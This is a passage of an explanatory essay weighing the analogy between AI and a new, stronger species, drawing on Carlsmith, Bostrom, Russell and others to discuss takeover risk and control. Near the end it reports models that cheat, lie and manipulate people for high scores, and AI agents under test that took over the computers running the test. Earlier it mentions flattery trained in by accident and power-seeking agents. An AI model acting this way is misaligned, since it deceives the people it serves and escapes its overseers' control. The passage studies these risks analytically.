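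This is a good argument against the idea that one isolated machine could suddenly outgrow the world, but it is weaker against a large population of AIs spread through the economy, which is closer to how companies now use them. Carlsmith points out that AIs can also form groups and use technology, and that human abilities and values constrain human organisations in ways that they would not constrain a company of AIs. AI that joins the human system today could also stop needing humans if it became self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

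### The species that builds its successor

Gorillas had no control over what humans would be like. In a Taipei Times commentary, Edoardo Campanella (2024) writes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line "by pure chance", whereas even the most advanced AI will be a product of human ingenuity. Campanella therefore concludes that AI's future is in our hands. Bostrom also calls it an advantage that humans "get to make the first move", and Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the comparison than the one he illustrates with mice.

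The objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. AI could be far more intelligent than people and still do what people want, if they built it that way. No extinct animal had the chance to build a more intelligent species that would do what it wanted, so the extinction record can't show how often such attempts succeed.

People have the opportunity the objection describes, but they may not use it well. Developers can accidentally train the wrong trait into a model, as they may have done with flattery, and one company's care doesn't guarantee safety if its rivals are less careful. Freitas-Groff thinks the species figure could be too high, because humans may get to design AI, or too low, because AI might improve itself far beyond any animal's abilities.

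### Living with a stronger species

Many animals have benefited from human dominance, at least in numbers. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, and pigeons and rats thrive in cities. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous in recent decades because people guard them. These cases make it look less likely that losing control leads to extinction, but they do little to show that the animals kept any control. Farmers decide when meat chickens die, usually at about six weeks old.

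Being useful to people protected some animals, but only while they stayed useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work. Horses had been part of the human economy for centuries, much as people would be part of an economy that AI had joined.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith regrets that talk of a second species is so often about conflict. He describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who visited a wild octopus every day until she trusted him enough to rest on his chest, and Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears and loved them, until one killed him and his girlfriend. Foster had little to fear from the octopus, but the bears were stronger than Treadwell and didn't share his affection. Both stories suggest that what happens to the weaker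 party depends on what the stronger one wants, which is why Ngo's question about AI's goals matters here.

### Evidence or illustration?

People who compare AI with a new species are usually explaining a worry. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes mentions people and gorillas "as a point of comparison". Delo's *Kako do varne superinteligence*, a Slovenian newspaper article of 2026, warns that humanity could soon be in the position of gorillas if nobody solves the control problem. Flam's *AI Thinks It’s Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ* (2025) is more sceptical and points out that intelligence is poorly understood, which makes it hard to rank species and machines on one scale.

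In September 2026, Russell said that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct because they can't begin to comprehend nuclear weapons, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. People may be just as unable to picture how they would lose control of AI. The analogy explains why a critic shouldn't demand a detailed story of the disaster, but it gives no reason to think that a disaster is likely. Russell's proposal doesn't depend on this analogy. He wants developers to prove that a system has the necessary safety properties before they release it, as aircraft makers must before they carry passengers.

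Biologists who warn about evolvable AI use other species as more than an illustration, because they name a mechanism, natural selection, and say what would set it off. Freitas-Groff also treats the fate of other species as evidence, although he calls his work rough and recommends adjusting the results. Carlsmith's 2021 report uses species only as background. He estimates the risk from six claims about AI, including that people will be able to build powerful agents, that those agents will seek power in unintended ways and that no one will stop them. He multiplied his probabilities for the claims and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

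More recent estimates can draw on the behaviour of real AI systems. In lectures in November 2026 (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A takeover need not mean extinction, so his estimate doesn't directly contradict Freitas-Groff's. He cites models that cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Developers can test whether future models do either, and the results could raise or lower his estimate but wouldn't change the record of past extinctions.
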